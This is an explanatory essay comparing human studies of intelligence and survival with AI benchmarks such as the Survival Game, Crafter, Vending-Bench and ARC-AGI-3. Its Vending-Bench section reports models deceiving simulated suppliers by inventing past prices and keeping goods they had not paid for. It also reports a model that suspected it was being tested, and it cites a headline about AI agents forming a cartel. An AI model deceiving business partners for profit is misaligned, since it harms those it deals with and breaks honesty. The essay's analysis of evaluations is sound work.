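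In Aberdeen, test scores were more weakly related to survival among men than among women. A woman who scored 15 points lower than another was 71% as likely to reach old age, while the figure for men was 83%. In The Psychologist, Deary attributed the weaker relation among men to the high scores of those who died in the war. That cannot be the full explanation, because the 83% figure includes only men who were still alive in 1950 and so leaves out the war dead. The relation was also slightly weaker among men in the 1947 survey, who were children during the war.

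### Children in Kenya and Alaska

In Scotland, the test and the dangers of later life came from the same society. Sternberg and another psychologist, Elena Grigorenko, went to places where the skills that schools teach differ more from the skills that keep people alive.

In 2001 Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues reported on 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a rural part of Kenya, where most children had parasitic infections. They tested the children's knowledge of local herbal medicines and gave them conventional tests of reasoning, vocabulary and school achievement. The correlations between knowledge of the medicines and scores on the other tests were close to zero or negative, even after the researchers allowed for the families' social and economic position. If one general ability decided how well children did at everything, these correlations should have been positive.

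Children who spend more time on schoolwork have less time to learn about herbs, so a negative correlation does not show that academic ability makes them worse at learning about herbs. Suppose a girl learns ten facts an hour and each week spends eight of her ten free hours on schoolwork and two on plants. She learns 80 school facts and 20 about plants. Her cousin learns only eight facts an hour, but he spends two hours on schoolwork and eight with a grandmother who knows the plants, so he learns 16 school facts and 64 about plants. He knows far more about medicines, although he learns more slowly in both subjects. The Kenyan result is therefore compatible with a general ability to learn, but it shows that a school test can be a poor guide to who has useful local knowledge.

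Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues followed this in 2004 with a larger study of 261 high-school students from Yup'ik communities in Alaska, some rural and one more urban. They measured reasoning and vocabulary with standard tests, and wrote their own test about hunting, fishing, weather and edible plants. The urban students scored higher on vocabulary, and the rural students on local knowledge. Adults and other students also rated each student's practical skills. Among the rural students, the test of local knowledge predicted these ratings better than the academic tests.

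This is partly because the local test covered the skills the raters had in mind, just as the chickadees' memory test resembled finding stored seeds. The ratings may also reflect reputation as much as skill. Neither study followed the children to see who survived, so they are evidence about knowledge that should help people live in a place, not about survival itself.

Sternberg later gave the example of Yup'ik children who could drive a dog sled from one village to another in winter, across scores of miles of tundra without obvious landmarks. He thinks most of their teachers would die in the attempt. No one has tested this, but he is probably right, because the teachers lacked the local skills, as did Franklin's sailors, who starved near people who were eating seal.

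Sternberg thinks that people in every culture use the same basic mental processes, such as recognising a problem, choosing a strategy and checking whether it works, but that the kinds of task on which they can show these processes vary. Asian peasants in the former Soviet Union, for instance, did badly on questions about imaginary situations because they considered the questions silly and refused to engage with them. Like a bear that has to judge coloured dots by sight, they may have had abilities that the test gave them little chance to show.

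### Whether general intelligence is itself an adaptation

If academic tests predict survival in Scotland but not who knows the medicines in a Kenyan village, general intelligence may help only with certain kinds of problem. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argued for a version of this idea, that general intelligence evolved specifically to solve problems our ancestors had never met before.

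In Kanazawa's account, life on the African savanna stayed much the same for over a million years, so people could evolve ready-made solutions to common problems. They did not need to work out what to eat, because those who liked sweet and fatty foods got enough calories. Occasionally, though, lightning set fire to the bushes near a camp, the worst drought in a century killed the usual plants, or a flood cut someone off from the group. People who could reason their way out of such emergencies survived more often, so this ability spread. Reasoning matters far more today, he argues, only because we have filled our surroundings with things that did not exist 10,000 years ago.

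The theory predicts that more intelligent people will be better at solving evolutionarily new problems but will have no advantage with problems as old as the species, such as finding a mate or recognising a cheat. If this is right, the mathematician's intelligence would help her in the city but do little for her in the forest, unless something happened there that inherited habits could not handle.

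One of Kanazawa's main examples comes from experiments by the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Many people make mistakes when checking an abstract rule of the form "if P, then Q". They do much better when the rule is a social one, such as a minimum drinking age, and they have to work out who might be breaking it. Kanazawa takes this as evidence of an inborn mechanism for detecting cheats that works independently of general intelligence. But even if everyone finds the social version easier, more intelligent people could still be better at it. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested this in 2011 and found that people with higher general intelligence did better on the social version too.

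In 2006 the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan replied that the g factor cannot be an adaptation, because it describes differences between people. An adaptation is a feature that members of a species have because it helped their ancestors, such as lungs. If everyone in a population had exactly the same mental abilities, their test scores would differ only by chance and would no longer rise and fall together, so the g factor would disappear. But each person could still reason about a flood or a fire as well as before, so the g factor can't be what natural selection gave them.

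The objection is correct about the g factor, but Kanazawa could restate his theory to say that the ability to reason is the adaptation and the g factor only reflects how people differ in it. He would then have to show that people who score higher have more of this particular ability, which his theory assumes.

Even in this form, the theory has trouble explaining how general intelligence could have evolved. Kenneth Koenigshofer (2017), in a paper also called *General intelligence*, points out that natural selection needs conditions that recur over many generations. A truly new problem doesn't recur, so nothing can evolve specifically to solve it. Kanazawa answers that new problems, though different each time, came up often enough for selection to act. Koenigshofer replies that selection could then adapt people only to something the problems had in common.

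He thinks they did have something in common. A fire and a flood look nothing alike, but in both, causes have effects, similar things behave in similar ways, and some events regularly occur together. Almost every problem animals have faced involves these relations, so selection could build a mind that expects them. On this view, general intelligence is an adaptation to very old and widespread features of the world. Chollet similarly reads the no free lunch theorem as implying that a broad ability to learn depends on assumptions that hold almost everywhere. The view also implies that a novel environment is new only in its details, since no learner could succeed in an environment without causes or regularities.

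The Army's records do not fit well with the idea that the usefulness of intelligence depends on how new a situation is. Tanks and landmines are as new in evolutionary terms as cigarettes, yet people with higher scores had a lower risk of death from smoking-related diseases and a slightly higher risk of death in the Army. The choice of jobs could explain the higher risk in the Army, but that would mean the danger of a job can outweigh any advantage that intelligence gives in a new situation.

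### Tests, schools and medicine in one environment

The high and low scorers in the Scottish studies did not stay in the same environment for long. Children with higher test scores go on to do better in school examinations, which help them get safer and better-paid jobs. The same society decided which skills to test, which to reward in school and who would work in an office or down a mine. Some of the extra years that high scorers lived therefore resulted from how Scotland treated people with those skills. Scotland may also have sent some of them to the front in wartime.

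Habits and technology matter as well. Calvin and colleagues discuss a study of more than a million Swedish conscripts, in which intelligence had a significant relation to only three of 20 types of cancer. Swedish men smoked less than Scottish men, so avoiding cigarettes may have given intelligent Swedes less of an advantage. The Swedes were also much younger when the study ended, which could be another reason for the difference. More intelligent conscripts were more likely to get skin cancer, possibly because they earned more and could afford more holidays in the sun. Calvin and colleagues did not find a significant relation between intelligence and skin cancer in Scotland, perhaps because their participants grew up before cheap flights to hot countries.

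A person who understands and follows a doctor's instructions may also live longer, but only where doctors have treatments that work. Intelligence could protect people from lung cancer only after someone discovered that smoking causes it. Before that, clever smokers lacked the knowledge they needed, as Burke and Wills did when they ate nardoo. Calvin and colleagues expect that the relation between test scores and survival could weaken in later generations, as fewer people smoke or work with toxic substances.

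The correlation between test scores and survival is good evidence that something the test measures went with a longer life in 20th-century Scotland, but much weaker evidence that the same thing would help people survive elsewhere. To show that, researchers would have to follow people with known scores through very different environments. The generation born in 1921 comes closest to such a study, because their scores on the same test can be compared with survival in both peacetime and war, and the relation seems to have reversed between the two.

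Even in peacetime Scotland, a long life is weak evidence of any one person's intelligence. Among 722 people in Aberdeen who had died, childhood IQ accounted for only about 3% of the variation in age at death (the square of a correlation of 0.18). Suppose we pick someone at random from either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring fifth of the 1947 survey, and learn only that this person reached 79. The chance that they came from the top group rises from 50% to about 59%. A high score would be a modest reason to expect the mathematician to outlive her neighbours in Aberdeen, and a weaker one in the forest, because it would not get her a safer job there.

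## AI tests modelled on survival

Several tests of AI systems turn survival into a score. Researchers can restart a system after it fails, so they can repeat a test thousands of times, count the failures and change one condition at a time. A soldier or an explorer dies only once, and that death doesn't show whether the same person would usually have survived. The Survival Game counts a system's wrong answers before its first right one. Crafter puts a program in a simulated wilderness where it needs food, water and sleep, and Vending-Bench puts one in charge of a small business that it has to keep solvent.

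### The Survival Game

Jingtao Zhan and colleagues proposed the Survival Game in February 2025 in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, which pictures natural selection as a queue outside a room. Their AI test replaces the queue with a single AI system that keeps answering a question until it gets it right. The number of wrong answers is its *failure count*. The examiner repeats this with many questions from the same task, such as recognising handwritten digits, to see how often each failure count occurs.

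Zhan and colleagues care most about how quickly large failure counts become rare. They compare the counts with a *power law*, a curve on which the probability of *x* failures is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). If *α* is 2, a count of 100 is a hundredth as likely as a count of 10. If *α* is 3, it is a thousandth as likely. Two thresholds separate three levels of intelligence:

| Level | How fast the probability of *x* failures falls | Mean | Variance |
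|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | More slowly than *x*⁻² | Infinite | Infinite |
| Capable | Between *x*⁻² and *x*⁻³ | Finite | Infinite |
| Autonomous | Faster than *x*⁻³ | Finite | Finite |

The thresholds follow from how we calculate a mean, by multiplying each failure count by its probability and adding the results. If the probability falls as *x*⁻², each term is proportional to *x* × *x*⁻², or 1/*x*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, because counts between 1,000 and 2,000 add about as much to it as counts between 10 and 20. With any larger *α*, the later terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite. The variance depends on the mean of *x*² instead of *x*, so its threshold is one higher.

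A subject at the Capable level finds answers after a manageable number of failures on average, but the number varies so much that the subject needs supervision. Zhan and colleagues would trust a subject to work alone only at the Autonomous level.

No real subject has an infinite mean failure count, because the list of possible answers is always finite. Zhan and colleagues treat a failure count as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possible answer, as with a monkey that types at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. This common simplification can make a system look much worse than it is. For example, if a question has 1,000 possible answers and the failure counts follow a power law with an *α* of 1.7, starting from one failure, the mean is about 12 failures, compared with about 500 for random guessing. The game would still put this system at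 the Limited level, the same as the monkey.

### How AI systems scored

Zhan and colleagues counted failures without having the AI systems make repeated attempts. An AI system typically gives every possible answer a score, so the researchers sorted the answers from highest to lowest score and found the position of the correct one. If it was fifth, they counted four failures.

This method easily produces thousands of failure counts, but it leaves out most of what people mean by trial and error. The order of the list is fixed before the first attempt, so a system can't learn from its failures. If the mathematician in the forest gets sick from one kind of red berry, she can avoid the other red berries, whereas a system in the Survival Game would go on to the next berry in its list. The failure count therefore measures how good a system's existing knowledge is, which is closer to adaptedness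 than to adaptability.

The simplest experiment compared three programs that learn to recognise handwritten digits. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence from each pixel, reached the Limited level. A multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, reached the Capable level. A convolutional network did best and came close to the Autonomous level.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a system is more intelligent the better it models its task. However, engineers did part of that modelling for the convolutional network before training. The first two programs treat an image as a long row of numbers, with no information about which dots are neighbours. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors to small patches of neighbouring dots across the whole image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a curved line looks like in each corner. Because this structure is a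 prior that suits images, Chollet's measure would discount some of the network's advantage, while the Survival Game counts all of it.

Every system was at the Limited level on harder image tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or finding the photograph that matched a written description. On the second task, even the best models had an *α* of about 1.7 or less. Larger versions of the same model did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before.

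The language tests are harder to interpret because an acceptable word can count as a failure. Zhan and colleagues showed a model the beginning of a text written by a human and counted how many words it ranked above the human's next word. If the human wrote "the bear was asleep" and the model ranked "sleeping" above "asleep", that counted as a failure. The researchers justify this method by assuming that the number of failures before reaching one particular answer is proportional to the number before reaching any acceptable answer, but they say they have not yet verified this.

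The method also produced an odd result in mathematics, where models scored better on competition problems than on sums for schoolchildren. This led Zhan and colleagues to write that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction". But the difference may reflect the formats of the two tests more than the models' arithmetic. In the competition problems, the model had to predict each next word of a written solution, and many of those words are easy to predict from the ones before. In the school problems, it had to produce the final number without any working, and a person who had to do that for a three-step problem would make mistakes too.

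### A forecast of 10²⁶ parameters

Zhan and colleagues then estimated how large a language model would have to be to reach the Autonomous level. They used models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 72 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. When they plotted *α* against the number of parameters, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay roughly on a straight line. They extended the line until *α* reached 3.

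For mathematics, law and coding, the line reached 3 at around 10¹⁸ parameters. It did so at about 10²¹ for more complex work, such as answering factual questions and writing academic papers, and at about 10²⁶ for general internet text. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the largest model anyone could then train had a trillion (10¹²) parameters, and that this limit would double every 18 months. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ would take 46 or 47 doublings, or about 70 years.

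This forecast, made in early 2025, rests on several untested assumptions. The largest model in the sample had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the forecast extends the line by a further factor of more than 10¹⁵. Zhan and colleagues already saw the curve bending downwards among the larger models on some tasks. If it kept bending, even 10²⁶ parameters would be too few, so they called their straight line optimistic.

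In another way the forecast is pessimistic, because it assumes that models improve only by getting larger. The same paper reports that newer models tended to do better than older ones, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success, had begun to work for mathematics and coding. Models can improve by training differently, by writing out their reasoning or by using a calculator. A line fitted to models of different sizes from one family can't show how much these changes would help.

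Later results are hard to reconcile with the practical meaning Zhan and colleagues gave their levels. By September 2026, several models with far fewer than 10²⁶ parameters could run Vending-Bench's simulated business for a year without human help, and the best ended with about 31 times its starting money. This is evidence that a system can work alone for a long time without reaching the Autonomous level on general text. A few terrible guesses matter less when a system can notice a mistake and try something else. The results don't refute the forecast itself, since Vending-Bench doesn't measure *α*, and a model could run a shop well while still ranking a few correct words very low.

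Zhan and colleagues also offer a theory of why the scores were low. They argue that in many human tasks a small change in the question can completely change the answer, as when one detail turns murder into manslaughter. They compare this to a pile of sand, where one more grain may move nothing or start an avalanche. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the failure counts of AI systems roughly do too. They infer that these systems memorise old answers and search outwards from them, without understanding the task. The resemblance is weak evidence for this, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. The sandpile model is one possible explanation for the failure counts, and the researchers would need to look inside the systems to test it.

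### Whether the game captures natural selection

Zhan and colleagues present their test as a version of natural selection. In the first version of the paper, a species passes as soon as one of its members survives. This makes passing depend heavily on how many members there are. If each of *n* individuals independently has a probability *p* of answering correctly, the species passes with probability

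1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Large numbers can make up for low intelligence when a species needs only one individual to succeed. If a species has a billion individuals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the probability that all of them fail is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the species is practically certain to pass. A species of 100 individuals, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, passes only about 63% of the time, even though each individual's chance is 10,000 times better.

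The failure count partly corrects for this. If each species could keep sending members into the room until one survived, the first would lose 999,999 on average and the second only 99, so the second would get the better score. But the species with the better score is more likely to die out, because it may run out of members first. Under natural selection, deaths are no disadvantage as long as enough individuals leave descendants. Grouse replace the birds that die in a bad winter by having many young, and a failure count would rate this successful strategy as unintelligent.

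One survivor may not be enough to continue the species either, because animals that reproduce sexually, such as bears, need a mate.

The game also omits heredity. Natural selection requires individuals to differ in ways that their offspring can inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave. Nobody in the queue has offspring, so the survivor's answer benefits nobody else. Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulation with these elements. Agents controlled by small neural networks move around a grid, gather food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Each offspring inherits its parent's network with random changes, so traits that help agents gather resources spread through the population.

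Adding heredity would make the failure count a worse measure of intelligence. If one member of a species guessed correctly and all its offspring inherited the answer, the species' failure count on that question would fall to zero even though no individual had reasoned or learned.

Zhan and colleagues could drop the comparison with evolution and lose little. Counting wrong guesses is a reasonable way to test how reliable a system is, particularly when errors have serious consequences. But the count measures reliability on a chosen task, whatever the source of that reliability, and the name "Survival Game" wrongly suggests a connection with life in a changing environment.

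### Crafter and Craftax

Danijar Hafner's *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced Crafter, a computer game for testing AI agents. It resembles a simple, two-dimensional Minecraft. The player has to find food and water, build a shelter to sleep in and fight off monsters. Each game takes place in a newly generated landscape of forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player's levels of food, water and rest fall over time, and neglecting them reduces its health. A game ends when the player's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

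The game has 22 *achievements*, such as drinking water, eating a cow and making a pickaxe. Some depend on others. To collect a diamond, a player has to collect wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, dig iron and make an iron pickaxe. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the diamond as the deepest and most challenging achievement. *AMAGO* (2023) explains that during training the agent gets a reward the first time it completes each achievement in a game, and smaller rewards that encourage it to stay alive and avoid danger.

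Hafner's score combines the percentage of games in which an agent unlocks each achievement. If *s*ᵢ is that percentage for achievement *i*, the score is

*S* = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ)] − 1.

This score is close to a geometric mean, so it gives more credit for a rare success than for doing an easy thing slightly more often. With only two achievements, an agent that always drinks water and never finds a diamond would score about 9%, while one that does each half the time would score 50%. Both have an ordinary average of 50%.

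Crafter scores agents on the achievements they unlock, not on how long they live. An agent that collects a diamond and then walks into lava gets full credit for the diamond, while one that eats, drinks and sleeps safely for all 10,000 steps may unlock only a handful of achievements. Crafter still tests survival indirectly, because an agent that starves early rarely has time to dig for iron.

In Hafner's paper, human experts scored 50.5%, the best learning program scored 10.0% after a million steps of practice, and an agent choosing random actions scored 1.6%. Programs have since improved greatly. In 2025 Antoine Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a program that obtained more than 67% of the maximum reward after a million steps in Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter. The experts' figure on this scale was 65%, or 14.3 out of 22. The program still scored well below the experts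 on Hafner's measure, because it seldom managed the hardest achievements. As with agents A and B, the ranking depends on how the researcher combines the results.

Matthews and colleagues' *Craftax* (2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. It also introduced the main Craftax game, which is much harder and adds elements from NetHack, an older dungeon-exploration game. Players must plan, remember and keep adapting as they discover more of the world. When the paper appeared, existing methods, including some designed to encourage exploration, made no material progress on the main game.

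A faster game also lets a program practise more. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) found that programs trained for more than a million steps could unlock almost all the achievements in ordinary Crafter. A score therefore means little unless we know how long the program trained. In Craftax-Classic, researchers can train a program for a billion steps, a thousand times the usual allowance, so it may score higher without being better at learning.

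Each game of Crafter has a new landscape but the same rules. Zombies behave as they did in training, and trees always give wood. Trees also look the same every time, as noted in the 2022 paper, which introduced versions of Crafter with objects in unfamiliar colours or numbers. Existing programs generalised poorly to these versions. A program that has learned to find food in thousands of green-and-blue worlds may have learned partly which colours to walk towards. Testing it with new colours distinguishes this fit from a broader skill better than testing it on another random landscape.

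Human players know before they start that water relieves thirst and that a pickaxe digs stone, and many have played Minecraft. A program that starts from random settings has to learn all this from the images and rewards. The human baseline shows how well experienced players do, but not how fast people would learn the game if they knew as little as the program.

Language models can bring more knowledge than either. *SmartPlay* (2023), a collection of games for testing language models, gives them a manual for Crafter taken from the source text of Hafner's paper. An earlier study had found that this text greatly improved the play of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Using a manual well takes ability, just as Amundsen needed ability to learn from the Netsilik. But the manual makes GPT-4's score a poor measure of how well the model could work out an unfamiliar world alone. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this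 problem by giving players no instructions.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, is a test in which staying solvent takes the place of staying alive. A language model runs a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, is very simple, but doing them all consistently for months is difficult. Models that began well often deteriorated. Some forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and then strayed further and further from the job.

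The human baseline in the original paper was a single person, who had five hours to play, started with $500 and finished with a net worth of $844. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,218, but in its worst run it ended with less than it started with. One participant can't show how much people's results vary, or how well someone who had run a shop would do.

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, describes the current version of the test. The model again starts with $500 and must pay $2 a day for its machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. If the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than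 ten days in a row, the run ends early. Otherwise it lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end.

Staying solvent is a very weak test under these rules, because a model that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days, while one that spent $400 on drinks nobody wanted would run out of money after 50. If Andon Labs ranked models by how long they lasted, an inactive model would rank above one that tried to run the business and did it badly. The final balance is a better measure because an inactive model earns nothing.

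In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted the same month, reports that three newer models averaged $14,428 (GPT-6 Sol), $10,537 (Grok 4.7) and $9,235 (Claude Opus 5.5). Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5.

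These models do far better than the first ones, but they may still be well short of what is possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The estimate was calculated without a person playing, so it shows how much room for improvement the simulation leaves, but not that people would do better than the models.

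A high balance also does not show which abilities produced it. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test with several machines, makes the general point that final outcomes show little about why agents succeed or fail. In the simulation, dishonesty can be profitable. Andon Labs found that all three of the new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to strengthen its position, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Two models equally good at planning could end the year with different balances because one was more honest. A real business that behaved like this might lose its suppliers or end up in court, so the score also depends on which risks the designers included.

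The harness also affects the result. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and a year of business produces thousands of messages, so the harness periodically *compacts* the record, replacing older messages with a summary. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model, at maximum reasoning effort, used about five times as much text for reasoning as its predecessor at the same setting, which led to more than twice as many compactions. The newer model behaved more honestly and earned less. Some of the drop in earnings may have come from better behaviour and some from information lost in compaction, which a different harness might have preserved, so the drop does not necessarily show a decline in intelligence.

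Success in the simulation also doesn't guarantee success with a real machine. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a model in charge of a small office shop to see how the simulated results would carry over. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, in which Claude started with $1,000 and ruined the business, buying items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in the simulation. The simulation may have been easier or the newer model better, and someone would have to run the same model in both places to tell which.

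### Knowing the test in advance

A language model tested on Vending-Bench 2 has already been trained on plenty of advice about wholesale prices, popular snacks and how to bargain. This is fair preparation if the question is whether the model could run a shop, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how the model would cope with a business unlike any that people have written about.

Some models may also have information about the test itself. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) reported a post by Andon Labs about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which suspected throughout the year that it was in a test. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a *price elasticity* (how strongly sales respond to a change in price).

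Knowledge like this could save a lot of experimenting. Suppose that sales of a drink fall in a straight line as its price rises. A shopkeeper who doesn't know this may need to try many prices to find the most profitable one, while a shopkeeper who knows it needs to try only two. If she sells 10 cans at $2 and eight at $2.50, each extra 50 cents loses two sales, and she can calculate sales at any other price. In practice she would try each price a few times, because the weather also affects sales. In Chollet's terms, she has stronger priors than the first shopkeeper, so the same profit is less impressive.

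Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, however. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and a test question when customers complained. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. 新智元 notes that its suspicions were partly correct, since the published rules warn of suppliers that cheat and go bankrupt. Suspicion may have made the model too cautious to earn much, although one model's results can't establish that. A simple correction for prior knowledge would have lowered its score further, because it would have assumed that knowing the test had helped.

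## Testing AI systems in environments they were not prepared for

A tester can reduce the advantage of knowing a test in advance by keeping a system unchanged and giving it tasks unlike those in its training. This works well for AI models, because their parameters stay the same after training unless someone changes them. If a model does well on a familiar test and badly on an unfamiliar one, some of its success on the familiar test probably came from fit to that test. A mathematician who moves from the city to the forest is harder to test this way, because she learns, tires and gets hungry in the meantime.

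A lower score could also mean that the unfamiliar test is harder, so the two tests should differ in little besides familiarity. Unfamiliar tasks are also difficult to find for a language model, because it has trained on much of what people have published online.

### Errors that follow from training

Language models start by learning to predict the next word of a text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used this task to predict the mistakes the models would make. They expected a model to be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness.

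One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that "bear" becomes "cfbs" with a shift of one. Applying the rule letter by letter works as well for strange sentences as for ordinary ones. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It seems to have relied partly on guessing what a sentence would probably say, which helps with predicting text but leads to errors when a coded message is unusual.

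McCoy and colleagues chose ciphers because they needed many mistakes to study and expected models to do badly on them. The result therefore helps explain GPT-4's errors but does not show how often it made them on ordinary tasks.

*Counterfactual tests* change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 27 is 42. In base nine, where the digits stop at 8, the answer is 43, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but made many more mistakes in other bases. It still did much better than chance, so it was not just reciting sums it had seen. People are also slower and less accurate in base nine, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned differently from a person.

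In 2024, the researchers who ran the cipher test repeated it with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text on all four tasks tested, which included ciphers and writing words in reverse order. But the gap between common and rare versions of the same task was smaller than in earlier models, so training in reasoning reduced the influence of familiarity without removing it. The model also wrote more reasoning before answering the rare versions.

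### Unseen tasks from animal research

Researchers can easily change the rules of a text task, but the task still consists of text. The Animal-AI Environment, released in 2019, puts an AI agent in a simulated arena and gives it tasks from research on animal cognition. The agent might have to go round a barrier to reach food or remember where food disappeared. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that the designers began with simple tasks that many animals can solve. They also hoped to find abilities that occur together in animals but that a machine can have separately.

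*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes the competition that followed, in which the organisers kept the test tasks hidden. Entrants could train their agents in the arena but had to invent the training tasks themselves. The tests were therefore new to both the agents and their developers, although anyone who had read about animal experiments could guess roughly what they would involve.

The arena also removes some of the differences that troubled Macphail. A child can do the same tasks at a computer, controlling the same simple body as the program, so neither has an advantage in strength, hands or eyesight. Their experience still differs, because a child has spent years learning that objects still exist when out of sight, while a program starts without that knowledge but can practise in the arena for millions of steps.

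According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best entries did much worse than a child in seven of the ten categories of task. The exceptions were retrieving food, telling quantities apart and *internal modelling*, which includes finding the way after the lights go out. The agents may have lacked broad ability, or they may have practised on the wrong tasks. They belong to an earlier generation of AI, so their failures are little evidence about models from 2025 or 2026.

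*Articulated Animal AI* introduces an agent with limbs. This makes the tests more like an animal's life, but it also means that differences in body affect the results again. An agent may locate the food but fail to reach it because it cannot control its legs.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of 135 simple games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each game, or *environment*, has its own rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

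The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the environment, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves except short animations, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. In one environment, for example, the player has to discover that some shapes are the walls of a maze and others are guards on patrol.

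Each environment is a game with at least six levels. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic rules, and later levels combine them in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), which introduces an agent for such games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public environments. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 environments private and uses 55 to test commercial models and 55 for a competition.

The designers tried to give people and machines the same starting point by assuming only basic ideas like those on Chollet's list, plus simple physics such as gravity. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two environments were different enough, they compared the length of one program that solved both with the combined length of two separate solutions. A shared program no more than half as long would suggest that the environments were too similar,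 such as one of 100 lines when each separate solution also had 100. They also aimed to make levels that a player moving at random would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### Scoring and human testing

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by how few actions it needs. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count. If *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number the AI system used, its score for that level is

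*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

A system that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which helps make up for weaker results on other levels but cannot raise the score for an environment above 100%.

Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose the baseline is ten actions on every level, and a model finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck:

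| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3/15 | 1.25% |
| 4 and 5 | Not finished | 0% | 9/15 | 0% |

Its score for the environment is about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that would have succeeded at six times the baseline therefore gets the same score on that level as one that would never have succeeded, which is a milder version of the mathematician's problem in the forest.

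This score counts only the experience a player needs within the game. It doesn't subtract what a system knew beforehand, as Chollet's formula does, but relies on the design of the environments to keep prior knowledge roughly equal.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate environments. They worked in 90-minute sessions without instructions and had up to 30 minutes for each environment. They received at least $115 per session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Ten people tried each environment, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

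ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people solved each one. A typical person might not solve them all, and someone who did could still score below 100% on the scale used for AI, because it penalizes extra actions. A person who finished every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44%.

The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If only four of the ten people who tried the level finished, the baseline is the third-best result, and the six who didn't finish don't affect it. A model that matches that baseline has done better than most of the people who tried the level.

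The selection of environments favours people in another way. When too few people could finish an environment, ARC Prize sent it back to its designer for changes, much as experimenters adjust a test until a pigeon can pass it. Nobody did the same for AI systems, so their low scores at the start may overstate how far behind they were. Their later high scores are also more impressive than the same scores would be on a neutral selection.

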